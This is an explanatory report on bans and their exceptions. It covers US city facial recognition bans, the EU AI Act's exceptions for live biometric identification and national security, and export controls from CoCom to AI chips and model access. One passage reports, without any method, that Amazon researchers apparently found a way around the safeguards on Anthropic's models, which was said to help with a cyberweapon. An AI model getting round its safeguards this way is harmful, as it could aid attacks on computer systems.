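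The 2022 rules therefore stayed in force, but the practice seems to have continued. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley 2026), an ACLU article, describes emails that the researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. The emails show officers still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that the network could find suspects. Wollenweber filed a complaint, which the police department dismissed on the ground that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Under that reading, a department could have outsiders run all its searches without being considered to use the technology.

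The ACLU, which campaigns against live facial recognition, inferred that the practice went on into 2026, but the records end in November 2025. The emails are still fairly strong evidence that officers sent requests despite the pause.

### Virginia's retreat to a narrower ban

Virginia reversed its ban faster than New Orleans did. In 2021 its legislature barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a state law expressly allowed it. The following spring, Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* reported that legislators and the governor were already working on a repeal, with amendments to win over the ban's supporters. The law they passed that year lets police use facial recognition for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a victim.

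Virginia kept its ban on live facial recognition. In 2025, The Washington Post counted it among four states, with Maryland, Montana and Vermont, that bar police from using the technology for live identification or tracking. At least 19 cities in nine other states do the same. In 2022, New Orleans also allowed police to search for one photograph but not to scan a whole crowd, a distinction Schelling would probably have recognised as an obvious place to stop. Within about a year, some officers there were receiving live alerts anyway.

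### Why a city cannot bind federal agents

Federal law overrides state and local law under the US Constitution, and courts have long held that states and cities may not regulate how federal agencies do their work. In 2026, Philadelphia tried to make federal agents on duty in the city show their badges and faces. A federal judge paused the law because it probably violated the Constitution, according to Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law*. A city ban on face scanning by federal agents would very likely fail in the same way.

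Federal agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection now scan faces on American streets with an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone, and the app returns biographical details and any deportation order. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and agents have used it on protesters as well as suspected immigrants. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app has made mistakes and that agents have scanned American citizens.

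The federal government has since extended a similar tool to local police. A Department of Homeland Security privacy document describes an app for local officers who work for ICE. These are apparently the officers in a federal programme that lets police from about 1,300 local agencies arrest immigrants on ICE's behalf during their ordinary duties. The app compares a face with more than 250 million records, then either tells the officer not to detain the person or gives a code for getting more information from ICE. The department keeps every photograph for 15 years. The document gives a launch date of September 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. The department says its methods are constitutional and that it respects privacy.

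It is unclear whether a city's ban would bind its own officers while they work for ICE. A city can avoid the question by keeping its police out of the programme, if its state allows that. Louisiana's felony law shows how a state could remove that choice.

Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public that no ordinance could protect people if the federal or state government demanded access to a city's system. This is a reason to ban possession of the technology, not only certain uses, since a government cannot demand data that nobody has collected. The argument is weaker in New Orleans, because Project NOLA's cameras exist whatever the council decides. Lagarde says he would refuse to help ICE, but the ACLU of Louisiana points out that ICE could subpoena his data.

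### What police say they lose, and what has held

Police object that these bans may force them to ignore a good lead. Mike Sena, who directs the intelligence centre that San Francisco's officers used, said that if his analysts identified a possible murder suspect, they were "not going to just sit on it". Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, made a similar argument after rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, leaving investigators with thousands of faces to identify. Kirkpatrick said that facial recognition identified one of the ten inmates who broke out of the New Orleans jail in May 2025. She wants the city to run its own live system, with limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests.

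Supporters' evidence is mostly anecdotal. Project NOLA claims that its live cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests, but it does not publish a full list and the city does not keep one. Crime in New Orleans has fallen since 2022, so the emergency that justified reversing the ban has passed, though supporters could say the cameras helped. An independent report on the city's policing after the New Year's Day attack of 2025, which killed 14 people on Bourbon Street, recommended drones and other new tools but not facial recognition.

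Police have wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after facial recognition matches. Courts can limit that harm without a ban. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue the detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud, allegedly because of a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that police may not arrest people on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling concerns arrests, so it would not stop anyone from scanning a crowd.

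Several bans remain in law despite pressure. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. It also loosened the rules on police cameras and drones. The city's current code still contains the ban on facial recognition, so voters who wanted better-equipped police evidently did not require its repeal.

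Live facial recognition has also remained rare in American cities, including those without a ban. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried it on a busy street in 2001, but according to their logs it made many errors and identified no one from the police database. Stanley recounts that Chicago and Detroit later invested in similar technology but never turned it on because they expected public opposition. Until Project NOLA, only three small jurisdictions were known to have put it on their streets. This rarity suggests that public disapproval has prevented much of the use that a ban might be credited with preventing. European Union law, by contrast, forbids police to use it in public places, with listed exceptions.

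Local politicians are still willing to refuse surveillance technology. In September 2026 New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*). In October a San Diego council committee voted to end the city's use of Flock's licence-plate cameras, which record passing cars, but the full council still had to approve this and the mayor could veto it (Bowen 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Licence-plate cameras are much more common than live facial recognition, so ending a programme means taking away a tool officers use every day.

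### What nobody has counted

No one knows how many face searches police in cities with bans have obtained from other agencies. Reporters who closely examined two police departments found 13 in Austin and five in San Francisco, but the other bans have had no comparable scrutiny. The number of searches that officers decided not to request because of a ban is also unknown, and it would show how much the bans achieve.

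No one has measured whether a ban changes the share of crimes that police solve or the number of innocent people they arrest. Researchers could compare cities before and after a ban, but few cities have adopted one, and most did so around 2020, when the pandemic and the protests were changing crime and policing everywhere. In New Orleans, Kirkpatrick opened a review in 2025 of how many arrests followed live alerts and how often the matches were wrong. The review could not produce a reliable error rate without a record of every alert, including those that led to no arrest.

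## What do the exceptions in the European Union's AI bans allow?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, restricts police facial recognition less than San Francisco does. It bans only live use in public places, and lists exceptions even to that. A separate clause exempts national security, defence and military uses from the whole Act.

The Act's outright bans are in Article 5. The original eight took effect in February 2025. They forbid AI that:

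- manipulates people harmfully
- exploits people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty
- scores people on their social behaviour
- predicts crimes from someone's profile alone
- builds face databases by scraping the internet
- reads emotions at work or school
- infers traits such as race or religion from people's bodies
- identifies people live for the police

Several of these bans have their own exceptions. For example, employers may use AI to read emotions for medical or safety reasons. The ban on scraping has no exceptions, even for police.

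*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added two bans, one on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and one on AI that makes sexual images of children. Both apply from 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

### What counts as live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) forbids "the use of 'real-time' remote biometric identification systems" by law enforcement in public places, and each part of the quoted phrase excludes some uses from the ban.

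The ban on live remote identification covers using the systems but not selling them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A police force may own the cameras and the software and keep them ready. "Remote" identification means picking people out without their active involvement, so the ban does not cover checking a traveller who holds a passport to an airport gate. The ban applies in public places, which include streets, stations and stadiums but not prisons, border crossings or the internet. It does not apply to a supermarket that scans its customers for shoplifters for its own purposes, although EU data protection law restricts this severely. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU policing law that put their police wholly or partly outside the ban.

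The condition that matters most is "real-time". Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban does not cover searches of recordings, which the Act only regulates. Police who film a march and run the faces through a database the next morning are not breaking Article 5. To stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting a minute, the Act counts searches after short delays as live. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat a search as live unless the delay is long enough that the person has probably left the scene. This test is sensible for a thief at a railway station, but it works less well for a demonstration, where people may stay for hours or leave after ten minutes.

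Searches of recordings are also supposed to have safeguards. Police looking for a suspect must ask a judge or another authority for approval within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a possible suspect for the first time from facts tied to the crime. That exception covers the most common kind of police face search, which uses a still from a security camera. The Act also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

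These safeguards belong to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the July amendment, says legislators postponed those rules to December 2027 for this kind of system. It adds that they rolled back nothing already in force, which is correct only because the safeguards had not yet started to apply. Until they do, police searches of recordings depend on data protection law and national rules.

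### Three exceptions and a judge

Police may use live facial recognition where it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording in *Article 5*.

- They may search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
- They may act against a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
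- They may look for a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years.

Police may use live recognition only if their country has passed a law permitting it. A country may permit less than the Act allows, or nothing at all. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* describes these steps as strict safeguards. Each use needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision binds the police. The approval limits the time, the place and the people sought, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are already looking for. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and the regulators report to the Commission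 every year.

In an emergency, the police can start before they have approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. Deletion does not undo an arrest made in the meantime, though the Act forbids any decision that harms someone based on a match alone.

In effect, the Act combines a listed exception with a waiver that someone outside the police signs. This is much tighter than the arrangement in New Orleans, but a government on permanent terrorism alert could argue that an attack is always "foreseeable", and the only safeguard would then be the judge's insistence on a particular suspect, place and time. The public also learns less than one might expect from a register, because police entries go into a closed part of the database and the Commission publishes only aggregate figures.

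Campaigners for a full ban had a more basic objection: a city that installs live recognition for kidnappings has it ready for every other use. Supporters replied that it would be hard to justify leaving the tool off while a kidnapped child was being driven across a city. Both are right, and the Act lets cities install the systems but controls who may switch them on.

### The clause that switches the Act off

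Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the whole Act, including all ten bans, if they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Any type of body can rely on this exclusion, whether it is an intelligence service or a private contractor. It does not have to ask a judge, register the system or tell a regulator that it is doing so.

The Act does not define national security. In a 2020 case about telephone data, the EU's Court of Justice described it as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, giving terrorism as an example. But terrorism is also one of the listed exceptions for police. A government searching for a suspected bomber can therefore choose whether to treat the search as policing, which requires a judge and a record, or as national security, which does not.

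The main limit on the Act's security exclusions is the word "exclusively". Under the preamble, a system also used for law enforcement falls under the Act. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission wants the exclusions read narrowly, but the Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. The preamble also lets a system built for policing leave the Act's scope when it is used for national security, so the Act could apparently cover a camera network one day and not the next.

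Other laws still apply to uses that the exceptions allow. Some countries require a judge or a parliamentary committee to approve intelligence surveillance, and the European Convention on Human Rights covers security services too. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester. But such a ruling comes years after the surveillance, and only if the person finds out about it.

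Governments gave two main reasons for the exclusion. They argued that the EU had no power to regulate national security, because its founding treaty leaves this as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". They also argued that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force by military AI. The first argument is strong for a spy agency's own work but weaker for private companies, because in the 2020 case the court held that EU law still applied when a state ordered telecoms firms to hand over data for national security. The phrase about the type of body looks designed to prevent a similar ruling on AI.

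The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries that runs the European Court of Human Rights, included a similar clause in its 2024 convention on AI and human rights. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Its wording on national security improves on the EU's clause, though the convention has no inspectors to enforce it. The clause also does less damage there than in the EU's law, because the convention does not itself ban any use of AI.

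### How a full ban became a partial one

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, excluded only military systems from the law. It banned live recognition by police, with three exceptions, one of which covered suspects in 32 kinds of offence. In December 2022 the member governments agreed a position that also excluded defence and national security and let police use live recognition against threats to critical infrastructure.

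The European Parliament, by contrast, voted 499 to 28 in June 2023 for a text that banned live recognition in public places with no exception for police. The text would have allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. Six months later, after three days of talks, Parliament's negotiators gave up the full ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

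France pressed hardest for the national security exclusion, according to minutes that the reporting group Investigate Europe later obtained. Germany's governing parties had promised in 2021 to seek an EU-wide ban on biometric recognition in public, but most of the other 26 governments wanted exceptions.

In return for its concession, the Parliament got a final list with half as many kinds of offence as the Commission's draft, a higher sentence threshold and no exception for critical infrastructure. But the national security exclusion became much wider than the Commission had proposed. A government that can't justify an operation under a listed exception can still go ahead if it can classify the operation as national security.

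### One camera system under three labels

Suppose a city has 200 cameras around its main station and software that can check every face against a watch list.

| | Ordinary policing | Listed exception | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Spot known pickpockets | Find a girl kidnapped that morning | Watch for people an intelligence service calls extremists |
| Position under the Act | Forbidden, since pickpocketing is not on the list | Allowed if national law provides for it | The Act does not apply |
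| Who approves | Nobody can | A judge or independent authority, within 24 hours if urgent | Whoever national law names, perhaps a minister |
| Limits | Police may still search the recordings later | One person, a set area and set hours | Only those in national law |
| Record under the Act | None, as there should be no use | Registration, notice to two regulators, annual figures | None |

In all three columns, the same cameras and software process a commuter's face in the same way. If the intelligence service passed a name to the police, who then used the system to make an ordinary arrest, the Act should apply again, but an outsider would have trouble proving that this had happened.

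### Use and enforcement so far

Police in Frankfurt began using live facial recognition around the main station in July 2025. A law of the state of Hesse limits it to purposes such as finding missing people and stopping terrorist attacks, and a judge has to approve the search. Police in Britain, which has left the EU, face no such ban and scanned several million faces in 2024. The difference suggests that the EU rule restrains police, although public opinion and stricter privacy law probably explain part of the gap.

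A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which also describes enforcement powers as scattered among many bodies. The lack of announced action could mean that everyone is complying or that nobody is checking for violations.

### Hungary's petty offences

The hardest test came in Hungary, where parliament passed a law on 18 March 2025, within 24 hours and without consultation, that effectively banned Budapest Pride and made attending a banned march a petty offence. The law also allowed police to use facial recognition for every petty offence. Until then, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), police could use automated matching only for crimes and for petty offences that carry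 detention. In a press release, the president's office, Sándor Palace, justified the limits on assemblies as protection for children. The government did not cite national security.

Simon, Iwańska and colleagues, lawyers and campaigners at four civil liberties groups, describe Hungary's facial recognition system in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2025). Police send a still image to a state forensic institute's database of face templates, made from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and get back codes for the five closest matches.

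Whether this breaks Article 5 depends on whether policing a petty offence counts as law enforcement and whether the search is live. The campaigners say such policing does count, because EU judges look at an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label, and this seems right. They also argue that the search is live, since police at a march can connect directly to the database and identify someone within moments. But they inferred the direct connection from the statute and had asked the police to confirm it. The law, published in the official gazette Magyar Közlöny, refers to identifying an unknown offender, which could equally describe a search days later.

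The Commission did not settle the matter. A spokesperson said the answer would depend on whether police used live or retrospective software, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. A spokesperson also told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that using AI for facial recognition during or after Pride would break data protection law. In October 2025 campaigners were still urging the Commission to act, this time over a march in Pécs, as EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) shows.

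About a quarter of a million people marched in Budapest that June despite the ban. The police did not intervene, and the authorities later dropped proceedings against the organisers, according to Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*. Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election. Later that month the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the child protection law behind the ban on marches broke EU law. The ruling was not based on the AI Act.

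Hungarian police let the 2026 Budapest Pride march go ahead although the ban was still law, Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*. A legal expert quoted there suspects the change of government was the reason. In June, police could still run a face search for any petty offence, including jaywalking. In October the new parliament rewrote the child protection law, but Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions no change to facial recognition.

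## Do export controls hold when security is the reason for them?

Export controls bar a country's companies from selling a technology abroad because an adversary might use it. Security agencies therefore usually defend these bans, and companies and diplomats ask for exceptions. Soldiers and detectives asked for exceptions to the bans on poison gas, landmines and police face scanning, which governments adopted mainly to protect people. Governments have granted a great many exceptions to export controls, sometimes because a second security aim outweighed the first. The controls have still kept a good deal of technology out of adversaries' reach, except where it was software that anyone could copy.

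### A ban that expects exceptions

An export control consists of a list of items, a requirement to get a licence before selling them to certain countries or buyers, and an official who may grant the licence. In the United States that official usually works for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The BIS list describes items by technical measurements, such as a chip's speed. Selling a listed item without a required licence can be a crime.

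Most listed items have harmless uses and friendly buyers, so a control without licences would stop a lot of ordinary trade. But licensing lets a control weaken while its list stays the same. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case review" they don't start out inclined to refuse. Moving an item from the first policy to the second can turn a near-total ban into little more than a paperwork requirement. Outsiders seldom see this happen, because American law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

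BIS can also tighten a control overnight by notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one about AI models.

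### What CoCom's members let through

In 1949 the United States and its allies agreed to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom met in Paris, was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. The members agreed on common lists, and each government enforced them under its own law.

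A member that wanted to sell a listed item asked the others for an exception, and any of them could block it. Members made little more than a hundred requests a year in the early 1960s but roughly a thousand a year by the late 1970s. The United States had pushed for the strictest lists, yet it made more than half of the later requests, largely because its companies led the world in computers. The committee refused only a few in every hundred. Waivers had become routine, though the veto may still have deterred some requests, since governments had little reason to submit ones they expected to lose.

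After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States supported no further exceptions for Soviet buyers until 1989. During the 1980s CoCom also loosened its rules for China, which Washington wanted as a counterweight to Moscow. From 1985 members could approve many sales to China without asking the committee. Concern about the Soviet threat led to both the stricter policy toward the Soviet Union and the looser one toward China.

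CoCom had no inspectors, and its best-known breach came to light through a whistleblower. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian state company supplied their computer controls. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by telling Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler, permitted model. Congress punished both firms in 1988. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also has common lists, but no member can veto another's sale.

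### Encryption that was already abroad

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and officials readily approved exports only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys and far too many 128-bit keys to try them all. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

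The National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI feared that strong encryption sold abroad would soon be in common use at home. As a compromise, in 1996 the Clinton administration let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for investigators to recover the keys. Two years later the digital-rights group EFF built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

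Foreign competition further eroded US controls on encryption exports. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. Free American software also spread abroad. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached the internet in 1991. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In January 2000 the US government allowed exports of most commercial encryption, of any key length, after a single review.

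The government also had a security reason to relax the controls. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, partly because banks, power companies and ordinary firms needed protection from spies and thieves. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption made for export, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using it.

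In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and warns against copying the encryption model for AI. Vermeer finds that controls work much better on physical things than on knowledge or code. This fits the contrast between encryption and CoCom's milling machines, since a government probably has a better chance of finding a machine that weighs many tonnes than a copy of some code.

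### Nuclear rules for Pakistan and India

American laws of the 1970s cut off aid to countries that imported equipment for enriching uranium without accepting international inspection. President Carter used them to stop most aid to Pakistan in April 1979. That December, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress let President Reagan waive the rule for six years, and the administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid.

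Congress tried to limit the damage in 1985 by requiring the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until 1990, when Bush declined. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in 1989, and the timing suggests that the waiver lasted as long as Washington needed Pakistan, though American intelligence had also seen worrying new signs by 1990. The United States imposed further sanctions after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. President George W. Bush lifted most of them within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help again.

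In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group decided to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that put all their nuclear sites under inspection. India refused, but in September 2008 the group's 45 members exempted it under heavy pressure from Washington, which wanted contracts for American companies and a partner against China's growing power. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the last days. In return India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons.

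China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which did not meet the group's condition either. China argued that an older contract covered them. That contract did not result from the American exemption for India, but the exemption made it harder for the United States to object.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The rules set a fixed threshold, and Nvidia designed chips to fall just below it.

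| Date | Chips that needed a licence for China | What Nvidia sold there |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | At least 4,800 points and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second | A800 and H800, with links cut to 400 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | At least 4,800 points whatever the links, and many weaker chips, including most with 2,400 points | H20, with about 2,370 points |
| April 2025 | The H20 too | No H20s until licences were promised that July |
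| January 2026 | The same chips, but with case-by-case review below 21,000 points | H200, with about 15,800 points |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test based on links between chips. That stopped new sales of the H800 but did not remove those already in China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used H800s to train the model that made it famous. The H20's performance score is less than a sixth of the H200's, but the chip has more memory than the banned H100, which makes it good at running trained models. Nvidia broke no rule by selling it. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the H20 as specially designed to meet the American limits.

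The Trump administration later licensed chips well above the original threshold. Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the government received 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to approve the exports faster.

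On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made licence records public under a power that the export control law gives Congress. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and officials had approved 879,868. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) puts the approvals within about six months. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), 150,000 of those were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after their licences were granted.

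Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than US officials approved. Kessler told Congress in July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, Beijing was restricting the trade more tightly than Washington, issuing its own import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them outside mainland China, while Chinese-made chips took over the home market. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of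 the number officials had approved.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers also brought unlicensed chips into China, often through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects poor verification. Chips are small enough to carry in a suitcase, and BIS has few officers abroad to check that a server is still where the buyer said it would be.

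Renting chips was easier and mostly legal. A Chinese company could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. BIS guidance in June 2026 addressed one version of this third-party route. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. That rule dated from 2023, but exporters had come to doubt whether it still applied.

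The November 2026 rule covers renting GPUs in other companies' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies circumventing the controls through "data centers in third countries". Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that the pressure to tighten the controls came from outside BIS. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works.

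- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million points in total, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.
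- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Sales of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is American.

A Chinese company can still rent 700 H200s in each of several unconnected data centres. That is enough to run models for many customers, but it is awkward for training a very large model, which needs thousands of chips working together. The rule also depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers, so it encourages the use of shell companies, as the ban on shipping chips did.

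### Two models switched off for 18 days

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The order covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

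Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes what led to the order. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the flaw could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked either account. Hegseth, who was in a separate dispute with the company over military use of its models, publicly celebrated the order.

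The letter relied on a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both uses as novel and finds no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners, whatever their country.

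The harder question is whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user receives an answer, not the model's code or weights (the learned numbers that make it work). BIS advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. But Rozenshtein thinks the government has a plausible case, since an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled information. However, the order covered every answer, not only dangerous ones.

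This was redefinition, as seen in other bans, except that the government broadened the definition of the forbidden act instead of narrowing it. The November chip rule avoided the problem by requiring a licence to ship the chip, since shipping it is plainly an export.

Commerce quickly relaxed the controls. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the withdrawal followed a review of the security concerns. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued a week before, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

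So a security claim can also create a ban very quickly, with no published standard and no outside judge. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They advise smaller countries to hedge with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. An export letter cannot switch off these models, so they are in much the same position as encryption software in the 1990s.

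### Why officials said yes

Commercial pressure loosened CoCom's controls on computers and, later, the rules on chip exports. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, along with 188,000 jobs. Lost sales are easier to measure than the benefit of keeping an adversary from building a weapon. The US government's share of revenue from H20 and H200 chip sales also gives it a financial interest in granting export waivers.

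Governments sometimes relax export controls as part of a diplomatic bargain. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries at least half owned by them. That November, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) put the extension on hold for a year, as part of a truce in which China postponed its own limits on exporting rare earths. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had likewise linked the return of the H20 chip to the talks over rare-earth magnets. Nobody in these cases claimed that the technology had become safe. In May 2025, after protests from allies and industry, the government also decided not to enforce the previous administration's worldwide limits on chip sales, which had included the first control on model weights.

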